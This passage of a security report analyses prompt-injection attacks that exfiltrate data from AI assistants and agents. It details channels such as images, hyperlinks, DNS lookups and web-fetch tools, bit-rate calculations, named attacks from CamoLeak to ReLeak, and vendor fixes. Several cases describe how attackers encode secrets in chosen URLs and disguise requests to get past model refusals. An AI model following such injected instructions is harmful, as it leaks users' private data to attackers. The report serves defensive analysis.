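CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, prevents the model that plans the work from reading untrusted text. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program to do the job. A quarantined model with no privileged tools reads the emails or web pages. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results as variables that the privileged model never sees. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter also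 tags each value with its source and with who may read it, then checks the tags against security policies at every tool call.

For Dana's request, the program would fetch the new messages, have the quarantined model summarise them, and show the summary. The price list could spoil the summary but couldn't add a search of old mail, because the program has no such step, so the alarm code would stay in the mailbox. The quarantined model might still put something from the new messages into an image URL, so the integrator would also need a policy on what the chat window may load.

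CaMeL's weakness is that the privileged model has to plan for results it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They also had to add descriptions of each tool's output format, which is done once for each set of tools.

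On another benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that drop came from two older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 failed only 1.5% of the time. Even so, a company using one of the newest models would be taking a risk if it skipped CaMeL to avoid the lost performance, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt, and Fable 5 did far worse against Gray Swan's adaptive attacker.

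CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, which matters most when the attack is well disguised. Unlike the tests above, *The Framing Gap* (2026) used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and attacks that reframed the theft. It reports that 32.5% of these attacks leaked a secret from a model trained with SecAlign, a method for resisting injections, compared with 21.2% with no defence. CaMeL prevented the leak because the model that read the hostile page never had access to the secret.

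The protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Every attack that still succeeded on MultiAgentDojo worked this way. Sending instructions and data separately between agents reduced the attack success rate to zero, but lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

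### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which needs no special interpreter, recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties per session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything out.

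Invariant's test agent had all three properties. Lockdown mode removes most of the untrusted input, a token limited to public repositories removes access to private data, and a person who checks each pull request controls what the agent sends out. The user loses something different with each option, and can judge better than GitHub which loss matters least.

Meta publishes no measurements of how much the rule limits agents. The message that Copilot lost in the test of Microsoft's rule against outside email gives some idea of the effect. An agent can change its configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta admits that the rule suits background agents badly, because nobody is there to approve anything, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule also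 doesn't cover misinformation in an answer.

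## Exfiltration channels: images, hyperlinks, DNS and tool calls

Meta's rule treats external communication as one property, but an assistant can leak data through features not designed for sending messages, such as the image request that exposed Dana's alarm code.

Published attacks have used six kinds of channel. They differ in what triggers the request and whose computer sends it, which largely determines who can block it.

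| Channel | What triggers the request | Who sends it | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown image | The chat window displays the answer | The user's browser | Loading no outside images, a content security policy, or an image proxy |
| Hyperlink | The user clicks | The user's browser | Removing outside hyperlinks, or a warning that shows the address |
| Link preview | A message containing an address appears in a chat app | Usually the chat app's servers | Turning off previews for the assistant's messages |
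| DNS lookup | A program tries to reach a computer by name | The machine running the program | Filtering lookups, or asking before running the command |
| Web-fetch tool | The model calls the tool | Usually the vendor's servers | Limiting which addresses the tool may open |
| Writing to a place the attacker can read | The model calls a tool that uploads or posts | The tool | Limiting which sites and accounts it may write to |

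*ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, describes attacks on ChatGPT in which data left through OpenAI's servers before the user saw any answer. A company monitoring its own network could miss such a theft, as with the Teams relay.

Like Teams, the chat apps Slack, Discord and Telegram fetch web addresses in messages to show previews. The security firm PromptArmor points out that an assistant answering through such an app can therefore leak data as soon as it replies. As Willison (2024) noted, software that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. Its developer can therefore prevent these leaks without waiting for Slack to act.

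### How little a request has to carry

A request carries information because the model could have made a different one. Choosing among N addresses conveys log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If Dana's alarm code has six digits, there are a million possible codes, so sending it takes about 19.9 bits. The burglar's server can accept any address ending in six digits, so a single request can send the whole code without the burglar having to prepare a million pages.

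Blocking long web addresses would not stop this, because six extra characters look like an ordinary article number. The web-fetch tool Anthropic offers developers rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. That limit prevents a whole email from being sent in a single address, but a password fits easily.

An access key is longer than an alarm code. A key of 40 characters, each a digit or a letter in either case, has 62 possibilities per character and holds about 238 bits. If each image carries one character, stealing the key takes 40 requests. An attacker with a separate address for each of the 3,844 possible pairs of characters needs only 20. The table gives the smallest number of requests that could carry each secret.

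| Addresses to choose from | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for a 40-character key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 239 |
| 62 | 6.0 | 4 | 40 |
| 3,844 | 11.9 | 2 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 12 |

A model would probably struggle to convert a key into twelve choices among a million addresses, but working with one or two characters at a time is easy.

A limit on the number of requests helps only if the model also has few addresses to choose from. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack limited to ten characters per prompt because ChatGPT would open only ten addresses each time. A 40-character key would have taken four prompts, or two if each address stood for a pair of characters. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of fetches, but its documentation from early 2026 gives no default limit.

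A single image request can also expose an entire file. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could include external images, which triggered a request when the user opened the message. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who received one of these links in an image request could download the file.

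### Blocking images

The surest way to stop exfiltration through images is to load no outside images in the chat window, but this also removes charts and photographs that the user might want. Vendors who want to keep them need a narrower restriction.

A content security policy stops exfiltration only if attackers can't get data out through any site on its list. Microsoft's list for Copilot included the Teams relay, and Superhuman's included Google Forms. Salesforce's list for its assistant, Agentforce, still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers at Noma Security registered it and received details of sales leads in their own server log. According to Willison, Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on the URLs its agent could produce.

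Redirects are another weakness of such lists. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a check on only the first address can approve a request that ends at the attacker's server. OpenAI also found strict lists impractical for browsing, because people visit many sites and frequent warnings teach them to click through them.

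GitHub used an image proxy as well as a strict policy. When somebody saves a text file containing outside images, GitHub replaces each image's address with a cryptographically signed one on its own proxy server, Camo, which fetches an image only if the signature is valid. A model can't produce a valid signature, so it can't create a new working address with private data in it.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how, in June 2025, a researcher got round this in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers programmers' questions about their code. The researcher hid instructions in a pull request's description, using GitHub's hidden-comment feature. Copilot still read them when another user asked about the pull request, and it had that user's access to private repositories.

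The researcher had already asked GitHub to sign a set of image addresses, one for each letter and symbol, all pointing to the researcher's server. The hidden comment listed them and told Copilot to "draw" the private text as a row of these images. Copilot chose the address for each character, the browser requested the images through Camo, and the server returned transparent pixels. A random number at the end of each address prevented caching, so repeated letters still produced requests. The researcher used this method to steal the description of an unfixed security flaw from a private project.

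Every signature in the attack was genuine, but the choice and order of the images encoded the data, and Camo didn't check those. This does little harm on an ordinary page, where the author chooses the images without seeing the reader's private files, but in a chat window the model chooses them after reading those files.

GitHub fixed the flaw on 14 August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat. That change does not stop another version that Legit Security had shown, in which Copilot put encoded private data into a hyperlink for the user to click.

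### Leaks through name lookups

Before a computer contacts a site by name, it looks up the site's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). Other servers forward the request to a server that the domain's owner controls, so an attacker who owns a domain can log the names looked up under it. If a program looks up a name that begins with a stolen password, the attacker receives the password even if the program never connects to the site.

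Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on the developer's computer. It normally asks first, but it could run commands from a list of safe ones without asking. *Claude Code*, from security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that the list included `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`, all of which can look up names. Instructions hidden in a source code file made Claude Code read an access key from the project and include it in the name it looked up.

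The model refused a direct request for the key and refused to contact domains known for security testing, but it complied when Rehberger disguised the request and used an ordinary domain. Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested requiring approval for the four commands. Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June.

A similar leak affected the sandbox, or isolated environment, where Claude runs code for users of its chat app. According to Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox*, Anthropic's filter correctly blocked web connections to outside sites, but the sandbox looked up each site's name before the filter acted, so data still got out through the lookup. Zenity reported this in November 2025 and confirmed in December that Anthropic had closed the channel. By May 2026 a newer deployment had reopened it. Zenity then showed that replies to lookups could also carry an attacker's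 commands into the sandbox.

### Uploading to the attacker's account

An agent can also leak data by putting it where the attacker can read it. The agent in the GitHub demonstration did this by opening a public pull request. This can happen even on a site that the agent's developer fully trusts.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack on Claude's code tool, which could contact a default list of permitted sites. Data could leave through Anthropic's API, which lets customers upload files. PromptArmor later used the same route in Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files. The attacker's instructions included the attacker's Anthropic API key, so the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account (Willison, 2026). A list of permitted sites can't prevent this, because both accounts are on the same site. The API would have to check whose key the agent was using.

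### Restricting the web-fetch tool

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works with Jira, which tracks tasks as tickets, and Confluence, which stores documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Rovo's tool for opening web pages would open any address the agent made up. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a guide containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Following those instructions, Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and opened it. A user who later returned to the chat saw suggested ticket updates and no evidence of the theft.

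Administrators could turn off web search for the whole organisation, but that setting did not disable the tool for opening pages. Rovo also displayed Markdown images, which gave an attacker a second exfiltration channel. PromptArmor reported the flaws on 23 May 2026, and Rovo was still vulnerable when the firm published its findings more than two months later.

By September 2025, when Radware tested it, ChatGPT had a stricter rule and would open an address only exactly as given. Radware supplied an email with a ready-made address for each character and had ChatGPT open the ones that spelled out the secret, one after another, as in CamoLeak. To keep the characters in order, Radware used a separate set of addresses for each position. That takes 36 addresses per position for lower-case letters and digits, or 360 for a ten-character secret. Radware reported the method in September, and OpenAI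 fixed it on 16 December.

OpenAI now checks whether an address already exists on the public web. A crawler, which explores the web by following links, records addresses without access to anyone's conversations. If the address the model tries to open exactly matches a recorded one, ChatGPT can load it automatically. Otherwise, it tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the system as trying to detect when information from the conversation would reach a third party.

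This makes an attack harder, but an attacker can still use addresses that the crawler has recorded. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that a larger blog probably already has 36 recorded pages, enough for every letter and digit, and that an attacker could use thousands. Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. That would block an attack that uses one address per character as soon as a character repeated. Radware's numbered addresses never repeat, but they would require 2,480 recorded pages for a 40-character key in mixed case.

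### Spelling a name in hyperlinks

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) reports that Anthropic's web-fetch tool also had a rule against invented addresses. In the ordinary Claude chat app, the tool would open an address only if it appeared in the user's message, in search results, or as a hyperlink on a page the tool had already fetched. When Paul asked Claude to add a name to the address of a test site, the tool blocked the request.

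Paul then built a site whose front page linked to a page for each letter. The page for "a" linked to "aa", "ab" and so on, and the server created each page when Claude asked for it. Every address that Claude opened was a hyperlink on the previous page, so the rule allowed it. Claude spelled out Paul's name in the server's log by following these links.

Crude instructions didn't work well, so Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a security check that asked AI assistants to identify their user. According to Willison (2026), the check appeared only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a suspicious user opening the site in a browser would have seen nothing odd. Claude's memory feature adds a summary of past conversations to every new one, so some of the private data was already in the model's input.

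dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post on the attack, calculates that 27 hyperlinks per page, the alphabet plus a hyphen, give 4.75 bits per request. About 30 requests could therefore carry around 143 bits, enough for a name, an employer and a city. The post suggests watching for a run of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. That would catch this version cheaply, but an attacker could use addresses without such an obvious pattern.

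Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping the tool from following hyperlinks on pages it had fetched, which also removed a normal way for Claude to browse a website. The tool can still fetch addresses from search results, so an attacker who gets enough pages into those results could still exfiltrate data.

The rule is weaker in products that other companies build with Anthropic's tool, because the documentation also permits addresses found in user messages and in the results of the integrator's own tools. Both may contain a stranger's text, as Willison (2025) pointed out about user messages when the tool came out. If Dana's assistant used this tool and fetched email through the integrator's own software, the price list could include 60 addresses, one for each digit in each of six positions. The assistant could then reveal the alarm code by opening six of them.

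### When the channel is a vulnerability without the model

A component has its own flaw if it fails at its stated job when tested without injected text. Copilot's hyperlink filter had one, since a tester could have given it a reference-style hyperlink and seen it get through. Rovo's web search setting probably has one too. An administrator who turns it off would reasonably expect Rovo to stop opening outside pages, and anyone could check that by asking Rovo to open one.

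The CVE Record for the Claude Code leak, CVE-2025-55284, describes the flaw in the channel, so a developer reading it can tell what to change. MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) names the list of approved commands in its title, though its weakness type is CWE-78, operating system command injection. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* gives the cause as "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and mentions untrusted content only as something an attacker needs for reliable exploitation. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak instead describes the injection and leaves out the channel.

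Another Claude Code record, Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, describes a version of the web-fetch tool whose list of approved sites included all of huggingface.co. Anyone can publish AI models on that site, so the approval covered pages that an attacker controlled.

The flaw Paul found is harder to classify because the tool followed its rule. Anthropic's documentation permits addresses from earlier fetch results and warns of a "residual risk". A CNA could therefore call the attack a bypass of an inherently imperfect technique, which doesn't normally get a CVE ID. But the documentation also says the rule exists to reduce exfiltration, and this version let a hostile site supply an entire alphabet. Judging the tool by that purpose seems fairer to users, who care whether their data leaves and are unlikely to know the rule.

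A vendor whose chat window merely displays images has not promised to block anything. Google took roughly this position on Antigravity, its programming tool. According to Willison, it classed a researcher's report that the tool's Markdown images could leak data as intended behaviour. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, is stricter. It treats any web-fetch tool that runs without the user's approval as leading directly to an exfiltration vulnerability, because an attacker can make the model put private data in the request.

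That argument depends on the model complying. If developers have to assume that models sometimes will, as David C argues, then letting an assistant that can read private files load outside images is a design mistake, even though each part works as intended. The CVE rule on insecure defaults could cover it. The case is weaker for an assistant that only sees public web pages, because it has no private data to leak through the images.

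By default, Antigravity's browser tool could visit only approved sites, but the list included webhook.site, a service that lets anyone create an address and read the requests sent to it. This default is harder to defend as intended behaviour. PromptArmor used webhook.site to collect a user's Amazon cloud credentials.

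## Why vendors usually fix the channel

Most vendors that accept a report of a data leak close the route the data took, though Google classed Antigravity's image leak as intended behaviour. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat after CamoLeak, and Anthropic stopped its web-fetch tool from following hyperlinks after Paul's attack, but neither change stops a model from following instructions in untrusted text.

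The table covers twelve cases from 2025 and 2026. Each date is when the vendor made its fix or, if it made none, when the case became public. A dash means the case has no known ID.

| Case | Product | Date | Vendor's label or response | Stage fixed | CVE ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | May 2025 | AI command injection | Not disclosed | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Leak through name lookups | Claude Code | June 2025 | Overly broad list of safe commands | Channel | CVE-2025-55284 |
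| CamoLeak | GitHub Copilot Chat | August 2025 | Turned off images | Channel | — |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | Enforced a list of trusted addresses | Channel | Pending at disclosure |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | December 2025 | Restricted which addresses ChatGPT opens | Channel | — |
| Public issue to private repository | GitHub MCP server | December 2025 | Added an optional lockdown mode | Injected content | — |
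| Markdown images | Google Antigravity | Late 2025 | Intended behaviour | None | — |
| Zero-click flaw | Claude Desktop Extensions | February 2026 | Declined to fix | None | — |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2026 | Critical vulnerability | Unclear | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Name spelled out in hyperlinks | Claude chat app | Mid-2026 | Already found internally | Channel | — |
| SalesBleed | Salesforce Agentforce | August 2026 | Bypass of address redaction | Channel | — |
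| ReLeak (three chains) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | September to November 2026 | One of the three rated critical | Channel, in each chain | CVE-2026-78501, CVE-2026-124132, CVE-2026-124115 |

The vendor closed the channel in seven of the twelve cases. Only GitHub clearly worked on another stage, by keeping outsiders' issues away from the model, and it left that protection off by default. Google and Anthropic each declined to make a change. Microsoft hasn't said which component it repaired after EchoLeak, and the SearchLeak fix is also unclear.

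The evidence that Microsoft fixed the channels in ReLeak is indirect but fairly strong. All three chains began with an email containing hidden instructions, so fixing that shared step would have stopped them all at once. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft instead patched them separately, on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

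The twelve cases are not a random sample, and they probably overstate how often vendors fix the channel. Most are data thefts found by researchers who were looking for leaks. Attacks that run commands on a computer, such as those on MoviePilot and Amazon's Strands tools, may have no exfiltration channel to close. The table also covers only responses to reported chains, so it leaves out other improvements to the model. Newer models resist injections much better than older ones, but no vendor in the table appears to have retrained its model in response to a particular report.

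### Guarantees and likelihoods

In July 2025, a month after Aim published EchoLeak, Microsoft said that it prefers deterministic defences where it can build them. These guarantee that a particular attack will fail even though the model is unpredictable, while probabilistic defences only make an attack less likely to succeed. The system prompt, Spotlighting and the Prompt Shields classifier are all probabilistic. Microsoft says that reliably detecting an injection deterministically is still an open research problem.

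Microsoft therefore assumes that some injections will succeed and describes three ways to prevent them from doing damage. Customers can restrict which files Copilot may use, for example with sensitivity labels. Microsoft can block known ways of getting data out. It can require the user's consent for what remains, as in Outlook, where Copilot drafts an email but the user has to send it.

Its example of the second method is a report from Johann Rehberger, who later found the Claude Code leak. Rehberger showed that an injection could leak data through a Markdown image. Microsoft blocked the image technique and then, because it looks for variants of each reported flaw, took similar steps against some untrusted hyperlinks. The model could still follow Rehberger's instructions after these changes.

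The difference between the two kinds of defence grows with the number of attempts. If a model complies with an injected instruction with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that complies 1% of the time, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

| Compliance per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 300 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
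|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 2,995 |

Making the model ten times more resistant means the attacker must send about ten times as many emails, which costs almost nothing. But if the chat window loads no outside images, the attacker can't leak data through an image, no matter how many emails they send.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula overstates the danger. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts a success rate above 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. A likely reason is that some scenarios resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly, and the formula applies the average rate to all of them. But an attacker can also target many people instead of retrying one. If Copilot complies 1% of the time and the attacker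 emails 1,000 employees whose assistants all read the message once, the expected number of successes is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### What makes a channel easy to fix

A block on a channel is easy to test because the result should be the same every time and the test can run automatically before each release. A test of the model's compliance gives a rate that depends on the attacks the tester chose.

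The block also works however the injection in the email is worded, even if a classifier would miss it, because the software does not load the resulting address.

Another reason is that vendors often own the channel but not the model. In EchoLeak, the model came from OpenAI, but Microsoft wrote the hyperlink filter and could fix it alone. The difference in control is greater for smaller products, where a company that rents a model can't retrain it but can usually change its own chat window.

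Within a large company, though, a channel can cross several teams. Aim's co-founder blamed part of EchoLeak's five-month delay on finding the right people at Microsoft. The ReLeak dates fit this too. Cato AI Labs found the three flaws and reported them between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft took between 28 and 50 days to patch the one in Copilot's code tool, and between 87 and 109 days to patch the one that used Bing, a separate service. But Microsoft rated the code tool's flaw critical, so it may have prioritized that fix.

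Closing a channel also tends to disrupt users less than the alternatives. Programmers can use Copilot Chat without images, whereas GitHub's lockdown mode, Microsoft's rule against outside email and CaMeL's split between two models all interfere with ordinary work. Closing a channel can still be disruptive, as when Anthropic's fix for Paul's attack made it harder for Claude to browse.

Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, so it can fix the vulnerability by closing the channel, without having to show that the model would now ignore the email.

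### Copilot after EchoLeak

These advantages apply to one route at a time, and Copilot has had many. Zenity, whose researchers found one of the DNS leaks in Claude's sandbox, traces the theft of data through displayed images to a 2023 attack on Bing's assistant. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury demonstrated attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, a year before EchoLeak.

In January 2026, the data security company Varonis published Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, Copilot Personal. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected. A Copilot web address can contain a question, which Copilot starts answering when the page opens. The attacker replaced the question with instructions and sent the address to the victim, who had to click it once. Copilot's safeguard against leaking private data in the addresses it fetched covered only the first request, so the instructions told Copilot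 to do everything twice, and the second request leaked the data. The attacker's server then replied with further instructions, each requesting more data. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published.

SearchLeak, which Varonis published that June, did affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search:

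1. The attacker sends an employee a specially made hyperlink. It points to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters that look for suspicious sites are unlikely to flag it.
2. The employee clicks it. They don't have to type a question or enter a password.
3. Copilot's search gathers emails, calendar details and indexed files that the employee can open.
4. The data goes to the attacker without a second click.

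Varonis combined three flaws to do this. ThreatCluster's *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1* reports that none of them was enough for a meaningful attack alone, and that the stolen emails could include access codes and passwords. Microsoft gave the whole chain one CVE ID, as it had done with EchoLeak.

Varonis found another chain, CoSnitch, that August. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that it combined malicious web addresses with memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that the assistant remembers between conversations. Microsoft patched it on its servers as CVE-2026-24301.

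The attack in Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch arrived in a hyperlink, whereas EchoLeak's arrived in an email that Copilot retrieved. A filter on incoming email would not have stopped the three hyperlink attacks. They are stronger evidence that Copilot had many ways for data to leave than that Microsoft still let malicious instructions in through email.

ReLeak is a closer sequel. The team behind it had found EchoLeak at Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published it on 3 December, and Faisal describes the three chains. Each starts when an employee asks Copilot an ordinary question and it retrieves the attacker's unopened email, just as in EchoLeak. The data then leaves in one of three ways:

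- Copilot puts it in an image address. The browser loads the image through Microsoft's Bing service, which contacts the attacker's server.
- Copilot saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address with the data in it. Microsoft's background processing later opens the file and contacts that address.
- Copilot runs Python code that sends the data directly to an outside server, although its sandbox should have had no network access.

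The image chain has almost the same structure as EchoLeak's zero-click chain, with Bing in place of Teams. Both relied on a trusted Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address. Microsoft says it looks for variants of each flaw, so this one is hard to excuse unless the Bing route opened after the 2025 review. The code chain is a different kind of failure. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented the sandbox's block on outbound traffic. A deterministic defence provides a guarantee only if the software works as designed.

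Cato said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in saying so because it sells security for AI products, but the record mostly supports the claim. However, Cato knows of no attacks that harmed customers, and all three routes are now closed.

### The same web form at Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships. Its Agentforce assistants work with the records in that software, including notes about potential customers, called leads. A feature called Web-to-Lead lets a company put a form on its public website and turns each submission into a lead. A stranger can therefore write into the records that the assistants read.

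In 2025, Noma Security used this in an attack it named ForcedLeak. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* describes the steps. The attacker hid instructions in the form's description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters. When an employee asked Agentforce about that lead, the assistant followed the instructions, collected details such as customers' email addresses, and put them in an image address. The address was on the expired domain that Salesforce still approved. Noma had bought the domain for $5, according to BeyondMachines.

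Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the expired domain, and on 8 September it began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for all Agentforce output. The Hacker News (2025) quotes a statement describing the new control as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Salesforce thus assumed that injections would sometimes work. Noma also advised customers to check existing leads for unusual instructions and to validate what people type into the form. Ravia called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

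Attackers could still get in through the form. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records that Capsule Security used public forms to steal data through both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants. Salesforce and Microsoft had both issued patches by April 2026.

Zenity Labs then published SalesBleed on 24 September 2026. Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacker again submitted a lead with hidden instructions, which the assistant processed during normal work. The instructions made the assistant look up company names and deal sizes. Salesforce's control should have removed untrusted addresses from the assistant's output, but Zenity got data past it through DNS lookups. The attacker needed no Salesforce account, and no employee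 had to click anything.

Zenity reported the flaw in June, nine months after Salesforce started enforcing its list. Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August, again by repairing the control on outgoing addresses. Zenity points out that an attacker could have used the same instructions to steal anything the assistant's record-search tool could reach, not just the fields in its example. Limiting that tool to the lead in question would have reduced the loss from both ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, but an assistant that can't compare a lead with existing customers is less useful to a sales team.

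### New ID or old ID

A sequence like this raises the question of whether the vendor has a new vulnerability or an old one that it never finished fixing. If a fix is incomplete, CVE Program rule 4.2.8 lets the CNA either treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with its own ID or use the existing ID. The rule doesn't recommend either option.

Microsoft's first attempt to fix EchoLeak, in April 2025, was incomplete, and Microsoft made the later repairs under the same ID. For ReLeak, it assigned three new IDs. Whether rule 4.2.8 applies to ReLeak depends on which flaw the EchoLeak record describes. Microsoft called that flaw AI command injection. If that description is taken literally, the flaw still existed in 2026, and Microsoft could have reused the 2025 ID for all three ReLeak chains. But if the flaw was the gap in the hyperlink filter or the relay through Teams, then the Bing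 relay is a different flaw that Microsoft could fix separately, and the ordinary counting rules already call for a new ID.

The second reading fits Microsoft's behaviour better. Giving each exit its own ID and patch date is also closer to the test of independent fixability than giving EchoLeak a single ID was.

New IDs help security teams notice each new flaw, since many will have closed their ticket for the old one, but readers may not realise that the flaws are related. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), a record for a Copilot flaw published in March 2026, has practically the same one-sentence description as EchoLeak. The CVE rules recommend enough detail to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones, which neither description provides. Two of ReLeak's three IDs were still only reserved on 5 December, so Microsoft can still write more specific descriptions for them. It could also refer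 to EchoLeak in each, since Rule 4.1.14 recommends explaining how related IDs and fixes fit together.

### Symptom and harm

The main objection to fixing channels is that the agent can still follow an attacker's instructions. Copilot still followed instructions in a stranger's email fourteen months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. Each new feature can also create a new way for data to leave. Faisal observes that this happened as Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code.

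The case for fixing the channel is that it prevents the theft, which was the harm. If a model builds an address containing a password but the software refuses to open it, the attacker doesn't get the password. David C's argument that injection may never have a complete fix strengthens this case, because a vendor that waited for one would leave its customers exposed.

A theft requires the model to comply and a channel to be open. Closing one channel eliminates theft through it, however often the model complies. But if an attacker finds another channel, the risk returns to the full compliance rate despite the earlier fix. Halving the compliance rate roughly halves the risk through every channel, including undiscovered ones, but doesn't eliminate it. A vendor that only patches reported channels is relying on researchers to find the next one before attackers do. So far, there is little public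 evidence that attackers have got there first at Microsoft or Salesforce.

A vendor could improve its odds by blocking channels by default, so that software rejects any address the model has composed unless a rule permits it, whichever feature is making the request. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses was a step in this direction, but SalesBleed showed that it didn't cover name lookups. No list of addresses would prevent the covert channels Microsoft mentions, in which an attacker learns one bit from whether the assistant called a tool. Stealing Dana's six-digit alarm code this way would be slow and awkward, because it would take 20 such signals.

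The bigger gap is that some harms don't require data to leave. An injected instruction can make an agent delete files or run a command. Microsoft's other example is an assistant that sends phishing messages to the user's colleagues, which pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that SalesBleed also let an attacker make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. A filter on untrusted addresses might remove the hyperlink from such a message, but it wouldn't stop a request to phone a fake help desk.

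A vendor can still use a deterministic defence against these harms, but it has to restrict the assistant's permissions or require the user's approval. An assistant without a delete function can't delete anything, and one that must wait for the user to press "send" can't send phishing messages unnoticed. These controls can have bugs too. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, a report for The Next Web, describes how Manifold Security hijacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for the user's click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently. A programmer can fix this by making the assistant check where the click came from, which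 is as definite a repair as closing a channel.

Neither kind of fix helps when the harm is in the answer itself, such as when Dana's summary leaves out an invoice. Only a model that ignores the hidden paragraph, or a person who checks the inbox, would prevent that.

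## Scoring a chain whole or stage by stage

Vendors usually fix one stage of a chain but tend to publish a severity score for the whole theft. Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak covers everything from the attacker's email to the log on the attacker's server. If Microsoft had scored the stages separately, it could have justified a medium score for the gap in the hyperlink filter and zero for the Teams relay.

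### How 9.3 comes about

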